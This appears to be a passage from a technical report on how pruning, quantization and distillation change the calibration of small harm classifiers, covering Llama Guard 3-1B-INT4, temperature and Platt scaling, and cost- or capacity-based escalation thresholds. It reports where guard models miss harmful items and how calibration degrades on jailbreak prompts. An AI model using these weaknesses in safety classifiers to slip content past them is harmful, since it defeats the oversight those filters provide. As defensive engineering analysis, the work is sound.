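Removing layers from language models has had less predictable effects. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from each of five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, without retraining them. Attention layers let a model combine information from different words. The Mistral and Llama models have 32 of these layers and the Qwen models have 36.

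| Model | Task | Layers removed | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Science questions | 0 | 0.809 | 0.077 |
| | | 8 | 0.798 | 0.089 |
| | | 16 | 0.592 | 0.205 |
| Llama-3 8B | Yes-or-no questions | 0 | 0.821 | 0.060 |
| | | 12 | 0.800 | 0.055 |
| | | 16 | 0.807 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | Sentiment of tweets | 0 | 0.457 | 0.195 |
| | | 9 | 0.455 | 0.326 |
| | | 13 | 0.586 | 0.009 |
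| Qwen-3 4B | Sentiment of film reviews | 0 | 0.899 | 0.088 |
| | | 13 | 0.899 | 0.023 |
| | | 16 | 0.509 | 0.461 |

The researchers counted 31 of 40 combinations of model and task in which calibration got worse. Most of the exceptions were Qwen models, whose ECE generally fell on sentiment tasks. Within a model family, the effect also depended on how many layers were removed. Mistral's ECE on tweets rose sharply when it lost nine layers but fell almost to zero when it lost 13. Qwen-3 4B was much better calibrated after losing 13 layers, but after losing three more it did little better than guessing and was still very confident.

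Calibration can change while accuracy holds steady because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while calibration also depends on how far ahead it is. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning shifts the logits enough to change a model's confidence but often not enough to change its answer.

As with quantization, calibration error can rise or fall, depending on whether accuracy or confidence falls faster. On a harder set of science questions, removing 16 layers cut Mistral's accuracy from 0.504 to 0.373 and raised its ECE from 0.313 to 0.413. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence fell only from about 0.82 to 0.79. Removing 13 layers from Qwen-3 4B did not reduce its accuracy on film reviews, but under the same assumption its mean confidence fell from about 0.99 to 0.92, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank.

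Compression can badly affect an escalation threshold even when accuracy barely changes. Suppose pruning lowers every logit by 1. At a cut-off of 0.5, the decision changes only for pages that used to score between 0.5 and 0.73, and there may be few of those. But if the provider escalates at 0.1, the server no longer receives pages that used to score between 0.1 and 0.23, which are uncertain cases that a low threshold is meant to catch.

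Calibration fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not in all 15 sentiment combinations, where the answer is a word or two, but in only five of the 15 science combinations, where answers are longer. Tropeano and colleagues attribute the difference to random errors averaging out over longer answers. A harm classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe" would not benefit from this averaging.

The two studies differ in the type of network, the task and the retraining, as well as in whether they removed weights or layers, so they don't show that removing weights is safer than removing layers. Mitra and colleagues' results are probably the better guide for small image classifiers like Chrome's, although they are for confidence across ten equally common classes, not a harm score for rare phishing pages.

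### The distillation loss and its temperature

Distillation usually trains the student on a mixture of two targets, the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. The quantity to minimise is

L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, q) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

Here y is the true label, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and λ is the weight on imitating the teacher. The cross-entropy CE is small when the student gives the true label a high probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures the mismatch between p and q, and is zero when they are equal. The subscript T means that both models' logits are first divided by a softening temperature T.

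Softening raises the smaller probabilities. Suppose a teacher's logits for a page are 8 for "fake Amazon", 4 for "fake Netflix" and 0 for "benign". Without softening, the probabilities are 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and the student learns little more from them than from the label. With T = 4 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student can learn that the page also looks somewhat like Netflix.

The softening temperature in distillation is used only during training, and it does not correct overconfidence. If the student perfectly matches an overconfident teacher at T = 4, the gaps between its logits equal the teacher's, so it gives the same overconfident scores at T = 1. To correct a model's probabilities, engineers fit a separate temperature on labelled examples after training and keep using it on the device, as the next section explains.

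Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, used both kinds of temperature. They divided the teacher's logits by 1.5 to make it less confident, then divided the teacher's and student's logits by 4 as usual. A student that copies this teacher perfectly ends up with logits two thirds the size of the original teacher's. In a two-class model, a logit of 3 in the original teacher (a score of 0.95) would become 2 in the student (a score of 0.88).

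### Better-calibrated teachers and more accurate students

Kim and colleagues distilled 17 different teachers into the same two students, using photographs in 100 classes. The teacher's calibration error predicted the student's accuracy better than the teacher's accuracy did. Calibration error explained 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's, compared with 68% and 56% for teacher accuracy.

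A correlation across 17 teachers does not prove that calibration was the cause. The temperature of 1.5 is a useful test because it changes a teacher's confidence but not its answers. With standard distillation, this temperature raised the student's accuracy by 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points in 10 of 11 teacher–student pairs and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that an overconfident teacher adds little to the labels. They treat the teacher's probabilities as a blend of well-calibrated probabilities and the plain label, where k is the label's share. If training gives weight λ to the teacher's probabilities and 1 − λ to the label, the label's total weight is 1 − λ + λk. With λ = 0.9, the label gets 10% of the weight when the teacher is well calibrated (k = 0) and 55% when k = 0.5. At 55%, the student loses much of the information about similar classes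 that the teacher's probabilities could have provided. This explanation assumes that the teacher is overconfident about the right answer, which is not always true.

### How overconfidence passes to the student

The 17-teacher result is about the students' accuracy, but their calibration matters more for setting a threshold. Kim and colleagues measured calibration for two pairs, splitting the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts. The mean confidence figures below, in percent, are calculated as accuracy plus the overconfident part minus the underconfident part.

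| Student | Teacher's logits | Teacher accuracy | Teacher confidence | Student accuracy | Student confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV1 | unchanged | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.7 | 89.6 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | divided by 1.5 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| WRN-16-2 | unchanged | 75.6 | 86.8 | 75.3 | 86.5 |
| WRN-16-2 | divided by 1.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |

Both students were about as confident as their teachers. WRN-16-2 was also about as accurate as its teacher, so its overconfidence was almost the same as its teacher's 11 points. ShuffleNetV1 was seven points less accurate than its teacher, and its overconfidence grew from 9 points to 17. Even with the corrected teacher, which was slightly underconfident, ShuffleNetV1 was overconfident by 8 points. Phone classifiers are often far smaller than their teachers, so a provider should expect to correct the student's scores even if the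 teacher's are good.

Language models do not always follow this pattern so closely. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a teacher that averaged 74.5% confidence and 44.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Its student averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 21 but remained large. The paper's alternative is to train a small classifier, or probe, on the teacher's internal activations and use the probe's probabilities as the student's targets. The probe averaged 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and its student averaged 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. Because these are averages, overconfidence on some questions could cancel out underconfidence on others.

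Students also inherit a teacher's particular mistakes. Suppose a teacher gives a genuine bank page a score of 0.99. With λ = 0.9 and no softening, the loss for that page is smallest when the student scores it at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0, or about 0.89, so the correct label lowers the score by only about 0.10. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) points out that softening may not help enough, because an overconfident teacher's probabilities can stay too sharply peaked and the student then learns the wrong peaks.

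Giving the teacher less weight is one remedy. In *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) found that the heavy weight usually given to the teacher produced badly calibrated students, and that dividing the imitation term by the number of classes improved calibration but lowered accuracy. They recovered the accuracy by also training the student on altered images, such as blends of two photographs. The best students' ECE was up to five times lower than that of the same networks trained without a teacher.

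A different problem arises when the teacher has information that the student lacks. A server model might use a site's age and past reports, while the phone model has only a screenshot. Suppose that among pages that look identical on the phone, the teacher scores 80% at 0.99 and 20% at 0.01. The student must give them all the same score. The standard loss is smallest at the average, 0.79, which is well calibrated if the teacher is right. Some methods reverse the order of the two models in the KL term. The loss is then smallest at 0.94, the score whose logit is the average of the teacher's logits.

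*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes this effect in language models that learn from their own outputs under a teacher with more information. The student learns the teacher's certainty without having the evidence for it. A provider that distils a server model into a phone classifier can avoid this particular distortion by using the standard loss, or by giving the teacher only the information the phone will have.

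A threshold or correction fitted to the teacher may not suit the student. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that a student can match its teacher's rankings and still be poorly calibrated. For models that act in many steps, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will be too high where the teacher would succeed but the student would fail. It adds that whether calibration transfers to smaller agents is largely untested.

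### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Real products often combine all three methods. One example is Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a safety classifier from Meta that labels messages to and from a chatbot as "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the category of harm. At 440 MB, it is small for a language model but about 140 times the size of Chrome's image classifier. It takes up to 2.5 seconds to start producing output on an ordinary Android phone.

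Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, describe how they compressed it:

| Step | What changed | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.2 1B, with 16-bit weights | 2.8 GB |
| Pruning | 16 blocks of layers cut to 12, and 8,192 neurons in each block's inner layer cut to 6,400 | 2.1 GB |
| Quantizing the main layers | 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, with rounding in place during training | 0.9 GB |
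| Quantizing the word table | 4-bit rounding with no further training | 0.5 GB |
| Trimming the output layer | 128,000 possible output tokens cut to 20 | 0.4 GB |

Distilling the model from the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B raised its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training. The last step in the table should not change the harm score, because "safe" and "unsafe" keep their weights and the odds between them stay the same. The other steps can all change those odds.

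Fedorov and colleagues compared the compressed model with Llama Guard 3-1B, which was built from the same starting model but not compressed. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that a model flags as unsafe.

| Language | F1, uncompressed | F1, compressed | False positive rate, uncompressed | False positive rate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
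| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |

The compressed model did slightly better in English, and its F1 was as high or higher in four of the other eight languages (the paper's text says five). But its false positive rate rose in six of those eight languages and stayed the same in the other two. If a phone sent every item the model labeled "unsafe" to a server, the server would receive six times as many safe French messages as it would with the uncompressed model.

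In Vietnamese and Portuguese, F1 and the false positive rate both rose. On the same test items, that can only happen if the model also caught more of the harmful ones. A general upward shift in harm scores or a lower threshold would have this effect, but retraining may also have changed the ranking of the items, so these figures aren't enough to identify the cause.

Fedorov and colleagues report only the F1 and false positive rate of the model's final answers, with no calibration measure such as ECE and no results at other thresholds. A provider that wanted to escalate everything with at least a 10% chance of being unsafe could compute a score from the model's odds between the two answers, but could not tell from the paper whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance, or whether it means the same in French as in English.

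The paper also does not separate the effects of pruning and quantization on the scores, so it is unclear how their errors combined. If two steps cause independent random drifts with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04, the combined standard deviation is 0.05. If one step instead lowers every score by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, the total drop is 0.07. Distillation might then reverse some of that drop or add the teacher's own bias. To find out, a provider would have to score the same labelled items after each step and compare the results near its threshold, separately for each language it serves.

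## Correcting scores with temperature scaling and related methods

A provider can correct a compressed classifier's scores without retraining it. The usual approach is to run the finished model on a calibration set (labelled items not used in training) and fit a simple formula that turns its raw scores into more accurate probabilities. The best-known formula, temperature scaling, has only one adjustable number.

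### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the compressed model so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on the calibration set and record each item's logit z and label y, where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss, which is the average of −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)], where s = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)).
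4. Divide the logit of every new item by T before converting it to a harm score.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A harmless item adds 0.7 to the loss if its score is 0.5 and 4.6 if its score is 0.99. On average, the loss is lowest when the scores match the true frequencies, so minimising it tends to improve calibration.

Suppose a calibration set has 1,000 items with a logit of 4, of which 881 are harmful, and 1,000 items with a logit of −4, of which 119 are harmful. The table shows three candidate temperatures.

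| T | Score for a logit of 4 | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.432 |

The best choice is T = 2, which makes the score equal to the observed frequency. A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a temperature below 1 pushes them away from 0.5. No temperature changes a score of exactly 0.5, because its logit is zero.

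Real calibration sets have many different logits, and the best T is a compromise between them. This T may fit well on average but poorly near a threshold of 0.01, so the provider still has to check the scores there.

### The threshold has to move with the scores

If a provider corrects the scores but keeps the same threshold, the device sends different items to the server. Suppose the threshold was 0.90 and the provider then corrects the scores with T = 2. Halving the logit turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75, as in the earlier example, so the provider has to lower the threshold to 0.75 to escalate the same items. If the threshold stayed at 0.90, the device would escalate only items that used to score at least 0.988, and it would no longer escalate the item with an original logit of 4.

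For thresholds below 0.5, the error goes the other way. A threshold of 0.10 has to rise to 0.25. If it stays at 0.10, the device escalates every input that used to score 0.012 or more, which could overwhelm the server.

The same reasoning applies to any strictly increasing correction g, meaning one that preserves the order of the scores. Since s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t), a threshold of g(t) on corrected scores escalates the same items as a threshold of t on raw scores. The possible combinations of escalation rate and miss rate therefore stay the same. The correction changes what a score means, but it can't help the model tell harmful items from harmless ones. It also doesn't hinder an attacker, since any edit that lowers a page's raw score also lowers its corrected score.

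With more than two classes, temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within each item but can change the order of the items when they are ranked by one class's score. Suppose a model has 19 outputs that sum to 1, as Chrome's image classifier might. On page A, the logit for one type of phishing is 1 higher than that of its only close rival, and the other 17 classes are far behind. On page B, it is 4 higher than the logit of each of the other 18 classes. The probability of this type of phishing is 0.73 on page A and 0.75 on page B. With T = 2, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.29, because the gains of the 18 weak rivals on page B add up. A provider can avoid this reordering by combining the phishing outputs into one harm score before fitting T.

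*Sirius-Tiamat* contains a probable case of such reordering. Its model could stop after 20 of its 28 layers if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which the researchers chose so that stopping early changed at most 1% of decisions. The model ran 23.0 layers on average with raw confidence and 20.4 after temperature scaling. The correction alone could not have saved any layers if every question had two options, but the number of options varied.

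### What calibration adds to a cascade

Papers report large gains from correcting the scores, even though doing so doesn't improve a two-class filter's choice of items. In *EdgeBoost*, Said and Landsiedel (2025) built a cascade in which a small image classifier on a device sends uncertain pictures to a large model in the cloud. The device measures confidence as the gap between the two highest probabilities and escalates a picture if the gap is no larger than the threshold. Said and Landsiedel fitted a separate temperature for each dataset.

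| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Largest gain in the cascade's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.148 | 0.023 | 6 points |
| Stanford Cars | 0.126 | 0.037 | 8 points |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.028 | 0.017 | 1.5 points |

These gains are differences between the calibrated and uncalibrated models at the same threshold, where the calibrated model escalates more pictures. At a threshold of 0.3 on CIFAR-100, 25% of pictures scored below the threshold with calibration, compared with 11% without it. The device model was right on about 46% of the pictures that the system classed as hard. If the cloud model gets 80% to 90% of such pictures right, sending it another 14% of all pictures would by itself add about 5 or 6 percentage points of accuracy. Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from escalating more, which the uncalibrated cascade could also have done with a higher threshold.

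Comparing cascades at equal escalation rates is fairer. Said and Landsiedel compared their calibrated cascade with an uncalibrated one that escalates by entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. When each sent 30% of ImageNet pictures to the cloud, the calibrated cascade was 1.7 points more accurate with the smaller device model and 0.8 points more accurate with the larger one. At 10%, it was 0.2 points more accurate with the smaller model but 0.4 points less accurate with the larger one. Even these differences can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the two cascades also measured uncertainty differently.

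If a classifier's scores are calibrated, a provider can escalate everything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful and keep the same threshold for the next version of the model. With raw scores, 0.01 could correspond to a different risk in each version.

### Alternatives to a single temperature

Temperature scaling can correct scores that are too extreme or too flat, but other distortions need other methods.

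| Method | What it does to the logit z | What it can correct | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z/T | Scores too far from 0.5 or too close to it | Labelled items, as few as 100 in one study |
| Platt scaling | az + b | The same, plus a uniform shift up or down | Somewhat more, since it fits two numbers |
| Isotonic regression | Any curve that never decreases | Any distortion that preserves order | Many labelled items, including harmful ones with low scores |
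| Contextual calibration | z − z₀, where z₀ is the logit of a blank input | A constant preference for one answer | No labelled items |

Platt scaling is well suited to correcting the shift described earlier, in which quantization lowered every logit by 0.5. If the original model was well calibrated, 62% of the items that the compressed model scores at 0.5 are harmful. Temperature scaling cannot change a score of 0.5, but Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 0.5 raises it to 0.62. Platt scaling also preserves the order of the scores as long as a is positive.

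Isotonic regression sorts the calibration items by score and finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Suppose 35% of the items scored around 0.5 are harmful, but only 25% of an equally large group scored around 0.6 are. The method merges the groups and gives both a score of 0.30. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), isotonic regression can correct any monotonic distortion but is more prone to overfitting.

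Those steps are awkward for a filter because items with the same corrected score are tied, so a threshold sends either all of them or none. If no harmful item in the calibration set scored below 0.03, isotonic regression also gives every item below 0.03 a score of zero. To set a threshold at a 0.1% risk, a provider would need enough harmful items in that range to estimate the risk.

Contextual calibration runs the model on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats any preference for one answer as bias. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tried this on guard models, which are safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a blank message a harm score of 0.095, or a logit of −2.25. The method therefore adds 2.25 to every logit, which raises a score of 0.10 to 0.51.

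This correction lowered the average ECE on users' messages for five of six models, but only by 0.002 to 0.029. It raised the sixth model's ECE from 0.144 to 0.241. On chatbots' replies, it made calibration worse for seven of nine models. A blank message is harmless, so a low score for it may be right.

Liu and colleagues also tested batch calibration, which estimates the bias from the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled items. This is risky when the batch is mostly harmful or mostly harmless, because the method corrects for a real imbalance as if it were bias. On 100 prompts that were all harmful, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 0.076 to 0.249. If the average harm score for a phone's traffic is 0.01 and that average is accurate, batch calibration would raise an item scored at 0.01 to 0.5.

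### Which correction works best

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Ranking by ECE alone would favor a correction that gave every item the same average score.

For two classes, the best methods were Platt scaling on the logits and two close relatives, quadratic scaling and beta calibration. On two-class image tasks, which are the closest to Chrome's, Platt scaling ranked first, beating more than 80% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected scores beat fewer than 20%. This result comes from only 13 experiments on three datasets. On the older kinds of models for tabular data, no correction helped consistently, and applying Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of the logits made the predictions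 worse.

Binning methods often lowered the ECE while making the predictions worse overall. A smoothed version of isotonic regression beat the ordinary one, which is consistent with the problem with ties.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) also found that scaling with an offset did noticeably better than standard temperature scaling across 104 two-class datasets. Quadratic scaling, which adds a curve, was better still with large calibration sets but no better with small ones.

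Isotonic regression can work best when the distortion is unusual. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) studied models that predict which customers will leave a phone company. Training had given extra weight to the rarer outcome, and the scores formed two clusters. Temperature scaling failed to correct them, while isotonic regression was best for four of the five models. Harmful items are also rare, so a provider might well give them extra weight in training. Counting each one 99 times tends to raise the logits by about ln 99, or 4.6. Platt scaling can subtract this shift, whereas temperature scaling can only rescale the logits.

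For a small harm classifier, Platt scaling on the logits is probably the best default. It fits one more parameter than temperature scaling, and that parameter corrects uniform shifts in the logits, which compression, training weights and the rarity of harmful inputs can all cause.

### Results from content moderation

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports the largest recent test of temperature scaling on harm decisions. Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. For each model, Hu fitted a temperature on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half, over 20 random splits.

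| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

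All six were overconfident. For four of them the best temperature was about 6 to 8, and the ECE fell by a factor of 3.5 to 6. At a temperature of 6, a score of 0.998 (a logit of 6) becomes 0.73.

The corrections did not change any flags. Llama still flagged 85% of harmless items, and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama's high temperature results from its bias. It flagged nearly everything, so only about 52% of the items it flagged were harmful, and a single temperature could do no better than pull its scores towards 0.5. Before the correction, its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. An offset could have corrected some of this imbalance.

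The evidence is too weak to support Hu's conclusion that a provider can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature. The ECE figures measure the calibration of confidence, averaged over all items, so they don't establish that an item with a harm score of 0.05 has a 5% chance of being harmful. The fitting and test items also came from the same benchmarks.

Dedicated guard models were better calibrated than the general-purpose ones before any correction. On benchmarks the guard models had no documented training on, their average ECE was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But two of the four guard models missed many harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 8B missing 35% and ShieldGemma 9B missing 50%.

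Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the nine guard models they tested in 2024. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 on users' messages and 0.114 on chatbots' replies. They mostly reused a temperature fitted on one dataset for all the others, and the scaling helped much less than in Hu's study.

### Refitting for every compressed build

A temperature T applies only to the build of the model it was fitted to. If a provider fits T to the original model and then compresses that model, the correction can raise confidence scores when it should lower them, or the reverse.

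In *Sirius-Tiamat*, deleting the top six of 28 layers changed only 0.9% of decisions on familiar kinds of question but raised the ECE from 0.059 to 0.392. The shortened model's confidence scores were far too low. The best temperature for it was 0.24, which multiplies every logit by about 4. If the original model had been overconfident and had shipped with T = 2, reusing that temperature would have halved the shortened model's logits when they needed to be multiplied by about 4.

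Refitting the temperature worked well on familiar questions, reducing the ECE to 0.028 with labelled items. The researchers also fitted a temperature without labels, by choosing the T that brought the shortened model's probabilities closest to the original's on the same items. This gave an ECE of 0.036. A provider with plenty of unlabelled pages could do the same, but any errors in the original's calibration would carry over.

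Quantization can also change the best temperature for calibration. *TempQuant* (2026) reports that the best sampling temperature for a quantized language model differed from the full-precision one and varied with the model and the quantization method. Sampling temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next word, not how well its scores are calibrated, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that no fixed adjustment for compression would suit every build.

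The provider should record the calibration logits on the software and hardware that will run the model, for the reasons given in the section on quantization. It should record them before the final conversion to a probability, because no later correction can separate items that an 8-bit output has rounded to zero. Once the provider has fitted the correction, the phone doesn't need to apply it to each page. With T = 2, a corrected threshold of 0.75 is the same as a raw logit of 2.2, so the provider can ship a logit threshold of 2.2 instead. It has to recalculate this threshold for each new build.

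### Adjusting for how rare harm is

Calibration sets often contain a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic. If 1% of pages were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 harmful ones, too few for a reliable fit. Providers and researchers therefore collect extra harmful examples, and benchmarks such as Safety-Flag are about half harmful. Scores fitted to such a set are too high for real traffic.

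Bayes' rule gives the correction. If the share of harmful items is π₀ in the calibration set and π in real traffic, then

real odds = score odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. With π₀ = 0.5 and π = 0.01, the real odds are 9 × (1/99), or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 0.083. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability if 1% of items are harmful | Probability if 0.1% are harmful |
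|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

In the earlier example with 100 phishing visits per million, a score of 0.9 would mean a phishing probability of about 0.0009. That may be high enough to justify sending the page to the server, but it would be too low to justify a warning.

The correction for 1% subtracts 4.6 from every logit, so it is a form of Platt scaling with a known offset and keeps the order of the items. It assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same in the calibration set as in real traffic. This often fails for harmless items, because many benchmarks include safe messages that closely resemble dangerous ones. Harmless messages in real traffic rarely score as high, so a real message with a score of 0.9 would be more likely to be harmful than the corrected score indicates.

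### When the data change after fitting

A correction can go out of date even if the model stays the same. If a phishing campaign raises the share of harmful pages from 1% to 3%, the score of 0.9 in the table corresponds to a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.083. A provider that knows the new rate can adjust the offset, but a change in the content itself is harder to correct for.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of calibration items affects the results of temperature scaling. They fitted one temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes safe requests worded like unsafe ones, and another on 100 items from the same collection as the test items. These are the ECEs for three versions of Llama Guard.

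| Model | Judging | No correction | T from XSTest | T from 100 similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Users' messages | 0.286 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Users' messages | 0.268 | 0.260 | 0.199 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Users' messages | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.164 |
| Llama Guard | Chatbots' replies | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.116 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Chatbots' replies | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
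| Llama Guard 3 | Chatbots' replies | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.086 |

The temperature fitted on XSTest barely helped on users' messages and made two of the three models worse on replies. Using the 100 similar items helped every time, though the remaining errors were still large.

Calibration errors were larger on jailbreak prompts, which people disguise to get past a chatbot's safety rules. The six models that could judge users' messages had an average ECE of 0.508 on these prompts, and the XSTest temperature reduced it only to 0.491. One of the six, WildGuard, classified the prompts well, with an F1 of 0.928, but its ECE was still 0.349.

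In *Sirius-Tiamat*, the label-free fit gave better-calibrated scores on questions whose answer options had not appeared in training. With six layers deleted, the ECE on these questions was 0.148 with the temperature fitted to labels and 0.071 with the temperature fitted to the original model's probabilities. The original model's ECE on them was 0.075. This was one set of 273 questions, so it is only weak evidence that matching the original model is safer when the data change.

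Harmless changes in wording can also shift scores by more than any temperature can correct. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of two polite refusals by a chatbot, with harm scores of 0.02 and 0.59. With T = 2, these become about 0.13 and 0.55, still on opposite sides of 0.5. In the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, at least one rewording changed the label in 77% of cases where the original reply scored between 0.25 and 0.75.

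Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give similar scores to rewordings of the same reply. This cut the small Llama Guard's average rate of label changes from 51% to 18% and raised its accuracy on a separate benchmark from 68.7% to 72.0%. Across the models they tested, it lowered the ECE by up to 40%, which they say rivals temperature scaling. Unlike temperature scaling, this training can change which items score highest. It changes the weights, so a provider would have to do it before compression and then fit the score correction to the new build.

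## Setting tiers and thresholds from costs and review capacity

A provider can set its escalation threshold by comparing the cost of a miss with the cost of a review, or by working out how many items it can review. The cost rule needs calibrated scores, while the capacity rule needs only a good ranking.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful item, E the cost of escalating an item, and r the server's catch rate, meaning the share of escalated harmful items that it identifies. If the device lets the item pass, the expected cost is pM. If the device escalates it, the provider pays E and still misses the harm with probability p(1 − r), so the expected cost is E + p(1 − r)M. Escalating is cheaper when

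p × M × r > E, or p > E/(M × r)

With M = 50, E = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the threshold is 0.5/45, or about 0.011. The provider should escalate a page that has a 2% chance of being harmful, because a miss costs 100 times as much as an escalation.

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they can be measured in any common unit. They are hard to estimate because E includes the value the provider puts on not collecting a harmless page's address, as well as the server's computation, and M includes the victim's losses, which the provider doesn't pay. If M is really 100, the threshold falls to 0.0056, and if the server catches only 45% of harmful items, it rises to 0.022. The server's false alarms have less effect. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless pages at a cost of 20 each, that adds 0.02 to the cost of escalating and raises the threshold only to about 0.0116.

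The 0.011 is a probability in real traffic. If 0.1% of real items are harmful but half of the calibration set was, the Bayes correction in the previous section converts it to a score of about 0.92. A provider that set the threshold at a score of 0.011 would escalate many pages with almost no chance of being harmful.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, bound the loss from miscalibration in cascades that escalate when confidence is low. They assume that the large model's error rate doesn't depend on the small model's confidence. Under this assumption, a cost-based threshold is optimal if the small model is perfectly calibrated. If it isn't, the extra loss is at most the small model's average calibration error.

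The same argument applies to harm scores, but the limit on extra cost per item is 45 times the average calibration error, because M × r is 45. This limit is not very reassuring when harm is rare. If 0.1% of items are harmful, letting everything pass costs only 0.05 per item. An average calibration error of 0.001 allows an extra cost of up to 0.045 per item, which could in theory cancel most of the filter's value.

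Under the cost rule, the threshold depends on the costs and the server, not on the small model. Zhang and colleagues point out that it can therefore stay the same when a new, calibrated small model replaces the old one. Their cascades avoided about 47% of calls to the large model on six sets of multiple-choice questions and were slightly more accurate than the large model alone, partly because they sometimes combined the two models' answers. Total computation fell by only 16%, since every question also went through a small model about a third of the large one's size. A phone classifier is much smaller than that and runs on the user's hardware, so a provider would keep more of the savings.

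### The capacity rule

A service that handles 10 million items a day and can review 50,000 should escalate the 0.5% with the highest harm scores. A phone can't compare its items' scores with those on other phones, so the provider has to set a fixed threshold. It can take a large sample of recent scores, find the score that 0.5% of them reach, and send that score to phones as the threshold. If traffic changes, the threshold will escalate too many or too few items until the provider updates it.

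Calibration is unnecessary here, as Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Auditing the Judge*, because the rule uses only the order of the scores. If compression halves every logit, the provider measures a different cut-off but escalates the same 50,000 pages.

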